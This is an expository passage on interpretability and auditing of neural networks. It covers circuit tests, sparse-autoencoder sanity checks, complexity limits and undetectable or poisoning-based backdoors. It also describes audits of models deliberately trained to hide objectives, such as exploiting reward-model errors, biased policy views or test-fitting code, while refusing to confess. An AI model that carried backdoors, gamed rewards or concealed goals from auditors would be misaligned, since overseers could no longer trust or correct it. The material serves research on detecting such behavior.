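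### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly produces a behavior. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F a score for how well something performs the task. F(C) is the score after removing everything outside the circuit, and M∖K means the network without the parts in K. The criteria are:

Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

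Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of the circuit.

Minimality: for each part v of the circuit, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large for at least one set K of other parts.

A faithful circuit does the task as well as the whole network. A complete circuit also responds as the whole network does when parts are removed, which shows that nothing relevant is missing. In a minimal circuit, removing any part changes how well it does the task, at least when certain other parts are also removed.

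A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, as Network A with its backup unit shows. The backup is r = ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1), and the output is h1 − 2·h2 − 2·r. The circuit of h1 and h2 is faithful because it gets all four inputs right with r set to 0. When h2 is set to 0 in both the circuit and the whole network, the network still gets all four right because r corrects the output, but the circuit gets only three. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and adding r makes it complete. Adding a unit that never affects the output would make the circuit fail minimality.

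Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads. To test it, they measured how far the score for the correct name exceeded the score for the other name. This gap averaged 3.56 for the whole model, and the circuit's gap differed from that by 0.46, or 13%. They report that the circuit failed the hardest of their tests. They also left all the feedforward layers in place, so they did not test the 26 heads by themselves.

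Testing completeness fully takes a lot of computation, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) describes a test that takes less, which is to remove the whole circuit and see whether the rest of the network can still do the task. This test would miss the backup unit in Network A, because r can replace h2 only if it gets input from h1. With both h1 and h2 removed, the network always outputs 0.

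Researchers often report faithfulness as a ratio instead:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

F(∅) is the score with everything removed, so 1 means that the circuit matches the network, and a number above 1 isn't better. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits with scores of 0.07, 0.23 and 3.48. A circuit can exceed 1 by leaving out parts of the network that work against the correct answer, such as the GPT-2 heads that Wang and colleagues found to lower the correct name's score.

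*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how a language model picks up labels from examples in its prompt, had the same problem. A set of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the correct label. A random set of about the same size did roughly as badly as no heads at all, which is good evidence that the 79 heads matter. But an enlarged set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, so the set isn't an accurate copy of the model, and the paper acknowledges that its account isn't a sparse circuit.

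An assessor should also test a circuit on inputs that weren't used to find it. Some circuits carry over to new versions of a task and others don't, and testing is the only way to tell. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for the task with names contained 5% of the connections in GPT-2. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Another, found on a "letter" version of the task, had about the same faithfulness on that version (0.40) as on the two-person version (0.42).

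### When many explanations pass

More than one explanation of the same network can pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or. It was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

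They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 places where changing a step of the procedure and changing the matching activations always had the same effect. Both procedures passed, so even this stricter test could not determine which one the network uses.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

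A combination of Networks A and B shows how this can happen:

y = ½·(h1 − 2·h2) + ½·(g1 + g2)

If any output above 0.25 counts as a 1, the units from Network A get all four inputs right without those from Network B, and vice versa. An assessor who tests only faithfulness could therefore conclude either that the network adds its inputs or that it compares them. A completeness test rules out both conclusions, because the whole network still works after losing either pair of units. Méloux and colleagues required their circuits only to give the right outputs, so many of the 85 circuits would presumably fail a completeness test. But the test would not narrow down the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit.

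They considered preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more unit than an entirely different one. They think it is more promising to require an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including those it would otherwise leave out. They acknowledge that their networks are tiny compared with language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

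One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute over a popular method of searching for procedures in a model. Critics warned that the method can activate pathways that are normally dormant. Its defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

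This reply works as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. In the combined network, "it adds" and "it compares" predict the same outputs for the four original inputs. For (0.5, 0.5), the units from Network B give 0 but the whole network gives 0.5, which counts as a 1, so someone who had settled on "it compares" would have predicted the wrong answer. An explanation's usefulness on familiar inputs is therefore a weak reason to trust it on unfamiliar ones, which are often what worries an overseer.

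Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's behavior has one ideal explanation, given in terms of the network's learned internal structure. The experiments are compatible with this view because, even if such an explanation exists, current tests may be too weak to distinguish it from thousands of others.

### Trying the method on a random network

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method's explanations of such a network score as well as its explanations of a trained one, a high score is not evidence that the method has found something the trained network learned.

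Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each, some of which kept the average size and spread of the trained weights. They trained autoencoders on both the trained and random models, and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model then used the labels to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated a feature.

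The labels worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word's embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random models do well because their weights still turn the same word into much the same activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. In the random versions of the largest model, one feature responded to "small" and another to "tasks". These features are easy to label even though they don't reflect anything the model learned.

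The trained models had something extra that the scores didn't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, where one feature, for example, activated on a range of language about economic development. Features in random models mostly activated on one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find something meaningful in trained models, not that they find nothing. An assessor can ask for the same score on a random copy of the model, and for a measure that distinguishes the trained model from the random one.

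Another way to make this comparison is to randomize the method instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoder's own weights at or near random values. These came close to fully trained autoencoders on four standard scores:

| Score | Partly random | Fully trained |
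|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random autoencoders could still have learned a good deal. In one of the strongest versions, each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma 2 2B, one of the models used, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even so, the results show that the standard scores barely distinguish features learned freely from features that had to stay near a random starting direction.

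### Comparing the method with a simpler one

Testing on practical tasks avoids some of these problems, because an assessor can measure success without knowing which features are real. Sparse autoencoders are usually compared with linear probes.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. For each task, they tried several methods on spare data, picked the best, and used it on new examples, as a practitioner might. When they added autoencoder features to the available methods, they picked these for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The features brought no average improvement when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labeled, even though the researchers had expected them to help in those conditions.

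Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to oversight. The task was to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt.

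A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. A linear probe trained on the original autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the activations themselves. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

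The autoencoders did help to clean the data used in the comparison. A feature for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other accidental differences before training the detectors, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoders, which complicates the comparison. They note, however, that Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods too.

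Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether autoencoders break activations down correctly. Even a perfect set of features might not produce better detectors, because a small number of clear concepts may not be the best basis for classifying prompts. He also argued that a probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so its success shows that the task didn't require interpretability. One of the researchers replied that the gap was large enough to suggest the autoencoders had missed the right concepts, and that the team had also changed its priorities because of other failures.

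The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the probe gets labeled examples of exactly the concept it has to detect. An overseer who has such examples should use a probe, but one who doesn't know what to look for can't train one. The team agreed that autoencoders may still be useful in that case for suggesting hypotheses. Marks expects most of the value to come when an overseer knows what to look for but has no data that isolate it, as when trying to distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks people believe. He adds that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions of it should be useful already.

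Anthropic's later use of features to flag transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview fits this division of labor, because a feature only had to point to a transcript worth reading. This use doesn't show that a simpler method would have done worse, so it doesn't overturn the results above.

### A microprocessor with every transistor visible

The most direct way to test a method is to use it on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in the simulated chip, and change any of them, as it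 started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn how a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

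In the first main experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still reached its first image. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two games, for 186 it stopped only one, and for 1,565 it had no effect. The 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happened to need while starting up and the others didn't. By the reasoning common in studies of brain damage, one might wrongly conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors".

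Recordings were similarly misleading. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, just as some neurons respond to features of an image. The five transistors that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct role in setting brightness. Their rates probably varied with it because different stages of the game used the chip differently. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.

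Some analyses found real structure. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the processor's clock and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. A method for inferring which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. When the chip ran the game Pitfall, however, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. None of these analyses revealed the sequence of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

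More data would not have helped, since the simulation already recorded everything, at about 1.5 gigabytes a second. Jonas and Kording blame the experiments and the lack of a theory. Each game involves many operations at once, so disabling a transistor while a game runs can't show which operation it serves. Disabling it while the chip repeated a single operation, such as one addition, would have been more informative. They also had no hypothesis to test, such as that the processor contained an adder, which someone who knew about processors could have looked for. And they searched for individual transistors or overall patterns, although the design consists of parts within parts.

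The "Donkey Kong transistor" passes the removal test, since the game stops without it. It would fail the other tests, because it can't run the game by itself and the idea that it serves Donkey Kong doesn't help predict anything about a fourth game. Interpretability researchers have a better experiment than disabling parts. They can patch between two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Dallas" and "Oakland", which comes close to isolating one operation. But engineers designed the 6502 in separate parts, and a trained network may not have such a tidy design.

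### Networks and data with known answers

Neural networks can serve as known-answer tests too, if someone has built a known procedure into them. Network A, with its hand-set weights, is a small example, and researchers can also translate short programs into the weights of a transformer. An assessor can apply a method to such a network without looking at the design, then compare the result with the design. For instance, Network A with its backup unit would reveal the flaw in a method that relies on removing one part at a time.

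Geirhos and colleagues ran a larger test of this type with altered image classifiers. Activation maximization failed it, producing a donut for a unit that responds to feathers. Researchers can also plant a behavior instead of a procedure, as in the experiment in which auditors had to uncover a model's hidden objective. Marks, who worked on that experiment, reports that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning later proved a good alternative to autoencoders. Planting the answer let researchers compare the methods fairly.

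A known-answer test requires knowing the steps a network uses as well as the function it computes. Méloux and colleagues knew that their small networks computed exclusive or, but not how, because the networks had learned the steps in training. Setting the weights by hand makes the steps known, but hand-made networks tend to be much tidier than trained ones, and may give each step its own unit. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail when features share units.

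Researchers can include that difficulty by making artificial activations from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues stored 3,200 features in 100 activations, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would usually pass for a fairly good reconstruction. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, which allows a fixed number of features per example, found 43%.

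Autoencoders have done much better on other artificial tests. Heap and colleagues recovered almost all of 512 features stored in 256 activations when they chose the right penalty, and the autoencoder that Claude redesigned matched a labeled probe on its own artificial data. Crowding probably explains part of the difference, since Heap and colleagues stored two features per activation and Korznikov and colleagues stored 32. Nobody knows how crowded a real language model's activations are, so we can't assume that any of these percentages apply to one. But the features the autoencoders missed in the more realistic test were mostly the rare ones, and a dangerous behavior that seldom occurs may well depend on rare features.

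## What full access cannot settle

All the checks described so far take computing time, and some questions need so much that an auditor with every weight and years to spare could not finish. Suppose a network has 300 inputs, each on or off, and the auditor wants to know whether any combination makes it approve a loan it should refuse. There are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, and each additional input doubles that number. A billion computers that each tried a billion combinations a second would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

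The auditor doesn't always have to try every input. For example, take Networks A and B, the two exclusive-or networks, near the input (1, 1). If x1 = 1 + u and x2 = 1 + v, with u and v between −0.1 and 0.1, then:

output of A = 2 − x1 − x2 = −u − v

output of B = |u − v|

A − B = −2 · (the larger of u and v)

The two outputs therefore never differ by more than 0.2 in this square, which contains infinitely many inputs. For a large network, it matters whether such a shortcut exists and whether anyone can find it in time.

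### Which questions about circuits are hard

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work of solving it grows with its size. They call a method efficient if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists for these problems, though nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is easy to check.

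*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies questions about circuits in this way for networks made only of feedforward layers, which are also a component of transformers. One question is whether some circuit of at most k neurons gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. This problem is NP-complete. Checking a circuit takes a single forward pass, but a network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible circuits.

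The problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on every input, because checking a proposed circuit may then require testing every input. In Network A, h1 alone gives the right output for (1, 0), but no single hidden unit is enough for all four inputs. The all-inputs version of the problem belongs to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
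|---|---|---|
| Can some circuit of at most k neurons do the job alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce another run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include a part of every circuit that does the job? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
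| Which circuit of any size does the job, and what is one neuron it cannot lose? | Efficient | Open |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs but not to another? | Efficient | Open |

"coNP" marks questions for which one counterexample proves that the answer is no, while a yes has no known short proof.

Restricting the network often doesn't help. Finding a small circuit remains hard even for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of guaranteed approximation. Limiting the size of the chosen group does help with the question about surviving removals. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, so an auditor can test them all for a single input.

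If a circuit can be any size, binary search finds one efficiently. We list the neurons and test whether the first k alone give the network's usual output. All of them together do, and we can assume that the network doesn't give that output with none of them. So for some k, the first k neurons are enough and the first k − 1 are not. Halving the range at each step finds such a k in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The first k neurons then form a working circuit that fails without the kth, but the circuit may also contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that do nothing useful.

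Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method that removes components one at a time, whenever removal has little effect. The method runs efficiently, so it probably can't solve the hard problems, but it suits the easier one. The circuits it finds can therefore look right on the test data but contain unneeded parts or fail on other inputs.

Removing one part at a time has another weakness, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates with a toy circuit. Three of its parts compute x2, x1 and x1, and the output is the exclusive or of all three. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is always x2. Removing any one part makes the output wrong, so a search that tries only single removals keeps all three. But removing both copies of x1 together leaves a correct circuit with only one part.

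### Proofs that go beyond the tested inputs

Hadad and colleagues also found circuits with a guarantee that no finite set of tests can give. They joined each circuit to the full network so that both received the same input, then used verification software to prove that:

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of a chosen input

On standard image classifiers, circuits found by ordinary sampling disagreed with the network after even tiny changes to an input, while the new circuits kept their guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the regions around the chosen inputs. Similarly, the calculation around (1, 1) does not cover (0.5, 0.5), where the outputs of Networks A and B differ by 1.

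A proof can cover every possible input if the model has a convenient structure. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asked how much of an image a digit classifier needs. The classifier divides the image into 16 blocks with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion (4^16) inputs. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary over all possible inputs.

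The classifier is a decision tree, so each of its final branches covers a box of inputs that all get the same prediction. To find out whether a block is removable, Simas looked for two boxes with different predictions that overlap on all the remaining blocks. This search gives the answer without running the classifier on all 4.3 billion inputs. Simas proves that for a yes-or-no circuit without such structure, checking whether even one input can be removed is coNP-complete. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions with one formula each, but 300 hidden units can be active or inactive in up to 2^300 combinations.

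### Hidden behavior that no efficient inspector can detect

A dishonest developer could take advantage of such limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it slightly. The bank receives all the weights and the training data. For some kinds of model, the paper proves that no efficient inspector can tell the classifier from an honest one:

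| P(reports a backdoor, given a backdoored model) − P(reports a backdoor, given an honest model) | is negligible

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of the model's size grows. The theorem covers two kinds of model, each under its own cryptographic assumption:

- Models trained on random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves before a trained final step. The assumption is that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case.
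- ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The assumption is that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient method can find a faint pattern involving only a few of many noisy variables.

For an inspector who can only send inputs and see outputs, a similar result holds for any classifier.

The theorem shows that the backdoor is hidden, but not that the key gives its owner an advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the Fourier version, someone without the key can efficiently do better than its owner. Their own theorem gives the owner a large advantage and covers deep networks. It requires a random, fixed first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. In this case, the backdoor lets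 its owner find very different inputs with nearly identical outputs.

Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish these backdoored networks from honest ones, because the honest networks contain such pairs of inputs too. The inspector could find the pairs but could not tell from them whether the developer already knew about them. By the test of the imaginary copy, the developer's knowledge is a missing record, and no study of the weights can replace it. A record of how the developer chose the random numbers used in training could help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply those numbers, although this would also require proof that the developer used them properly.

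Neither theorem covers ordinary language models. Bogdanov and colleagues cite an extension to a class of language models, but it relies on program obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can extract its secrets. The extension is far from practical, and even the honest models it covers must contain obfuscated programs.

Some hidden behavior is easier to expose. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples installs a secret rule for when the model misbehaves, the training procedure has learned the rule from labeled examples. A defender with the weights and as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and recover a close approximation of the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install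 it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together for a learnable rule, and both stayed at chance for a hard one.

Even with the weights, the defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the behavior. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting whether a model has one.

### Removing what nobody can find

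*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as washing one's hands removes germs without finding them first. Its simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number r and has the program compute x + r and y − r, then add the two results. The r's cancel, leaving x + y. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the most common answer over many runs, each with a new r, is almost certainly correct, even if the program always gives the wrong answer when it adds x and y directly.

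The paper proves that related methods work on machine learning models if the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to a yes-or-no function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. These conditions apply to the task and not to the model, so a dishonest developer can't break them. The methods also don't require the weights. But there is little reason to think the right answer to a chatbot user's question is close to a polynomial, and the paper presents its results as preliminary.

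*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) studies a defender who faces a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defense is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defense is easier than learning, but impossible for types of function rich enough to support obfuscation.

### Is a network computationally irreducible?

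The hard questions above concern all inputs or all circuits at once, and they can be hard even for a network that runs in a microsecond. This difficulty differs from what Stephen Wolfram calls "computational irreducibility", which applies to a process whose result can be learned only by carrying out every step. Irreducibility would hardly trouble an auditor who wants one output, because a forward pass takes a fraction of a second.

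An irreducible process can also have properties that are easy to prove. If a program scrambles a whole number unpredictably and then doubles the result, we know the output is even without running the program. And no one has shown that trained networks are irreducible in general. Gao and colleagues found a nine-connection circuit for closing quotation marks, which describes that one behavior much more briefly than the whole network does.

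The idea may fit training better. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that training is a complex system, sensitive to its starting weights, and that some of the resulting opacity may be irreducible. *The Opacity of Descent* similarly argues that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution training will find, and understand it only afterwards. Sensitivity to the starting weights makes prediction difficult but doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. An unpredictable training run can also still produce a network that people can understand.

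### From the theorems to ordinary networks

Worst-case theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every network, but they don't show that the network an auditor is examining is a difficult one. NP-hardness describes how the work grows as networks get larger, so the term doesn't apply to any single network.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the circuit questions easier, but write that the evidence so far is against this. They cite circuits that proved unfaithful or larger than necessary, and results that varied between tasks. This evidence is fairly weak, since a poor method can fail even on an easy problem. They also note that the NP-complete circuit questions can be translated into satisfiability problems (finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions). Existing software often solves large practical cases of these,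 even though the general problem is NP-complete.

The undetectability theorem supports a firmer conclusion. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe models in which, under their cryptographic assumptions, an inspector who sees every weight and every training example has no efficient way to find out whether there is a backdoor. One such counterexample refutes the general rule that whatever is visible can be checked, which people assume when they argue that a model must be safe to inspect because all its weights are visible. An auditor who claims to have ruled out hidden behavior therefore has to say which method they used and which kinds of behavior it ruled out.

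### When the inspector is an AI system

Since opacity depends on the agent, an AI system might understand a network that people cannot. AI systems already save researchers labor and may also find structure that people have missed. But an AI system is a program, and "no efficient inspector" in the theorems covers every program that runs efficiently, as well as any person working with one.

An AI system could overturn the assumptions behind the theorems. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardized cryptographic method and were not expected to. The same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers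 testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

None of this has made the backdoors detectable. The December findings don't affect the new American standards for resisting quantum computers. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI und Kryptografie*, describes a result closer to the theorem, in which Claude found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. That attack exploits extra algebraic structure in the lattices. The assumption behind the Fourier theorem doesn't require that structure, so the theorem appears to stand. If someone found an efficient way to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, the proof that these backdoors are undetectable would fail, and networks that had seemed impossible to check might become checkable without any change to their weights.

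People also have to decide whether to believe an AI inspector. If it finds an input that triggers harmful behavior, anyone can confirm this with one forward pass, but they can't confirm a report that no such input exists unless the inspector also supplies a proof. Simas's audit procedure allows for this with three possible results: a certificate that the claim being audited holds, a pair of inputs that disproves it, or no verdict.

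## Using internal evidence in oversight decisions

An overseer who can't answer a question about a model should work out whether the obstacle is inaccessibility or opacity before choosing a remedy, because the remedy for one does little for the other. A contract, a legal power or a desk in the developer's office can give the overseer access, while opacity calls for research, which takes skilled people and time.

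Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice and a regulator investigates. The regulator could find out whether the company had replaced the model that week by checking its release records for an afternoon, so a study of the network's hidden layers would waste money. The regulator also wants to know what procedure the model used to produce the advice. It could spend a year in court to obtain the weights, but that time would be wasted if nobody was ready to study them.

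In the Crooked Timber blog post *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) compares such cases with plane crashes, where investigators use the flight recorder to work back to the cause. He writes that language models have no equivalent, and that after a failure it may be unclear which prompts or internal states produced the output. A regulator could require companies to keep the prompts, the version of the model, and the random numbers used to pick tokens. With these and the weights, an investigator could repeat the run and recover the internal states, though working out what they meant would still take research.

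### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers test how much each kind of access helps by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these tests at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

The hidden objective concerned reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. A language model can earn high scores by exploiting reward models' systematic mistakes. The researchers first trained their model on documents describing such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it to conceal this aim.

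Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model's behavior and tried to explain it, without knowing the objective or how the training had worked. Three teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send queries. The first three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attacks on the model's behavior. One attack had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model not to reveal its objective as an assistant doesn't necessarily stop it from revealing the objective when it writes as someone else.

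The fourth team did not find the objective. It could observe odd habits in the model's answers, but it could not read activations, train the model further or search for the documents that explained what those habits had in common.

The audit is weaker evidence for white-box access than people sometimes assume. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams had failed by chance, the probability that it would be the team limited to queries was one in four. The successful teams also had two advantages, the weights and the data, and Marks later reported that ordinary semantic search of the data was a good alternative to autoencoders. The audit therefore supports a right of access for auditors, including access to the training records, more clearly than it supports any method for reading activations.

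Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports on AI agents that played it many times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. However, the researchers developed the agents on the same game, so the results may not carry over to other models.

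### Tests in which questioning worked better

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on many more models. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the versions learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

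The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. The auditor could chat with each model and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The table gives some of the results.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
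| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The auditor adds a direction linked to honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the three best tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

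Tools that read or changed activations did best on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

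Averages hide some large successes. In one set of runs, the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But with prompts from a helper model instead, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model secretly wrote code to fit specific tests instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles.

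Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool produces good evidence but the auditor fails to use it. They think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and much stronger agents than Claude Haiku 4.5 already exist. The comparison therefore shows how much the tools helped one weak auditor, and they may help a better one more.

The best-performing tools also require more than a chat window. Text completion and prefilling need control over the exact text that enters the network, which many public interfaces don't offer. An auditor negotiating for black-box access should ask specifically for this control, since the company gives up much less by granting it than by handing over weights.

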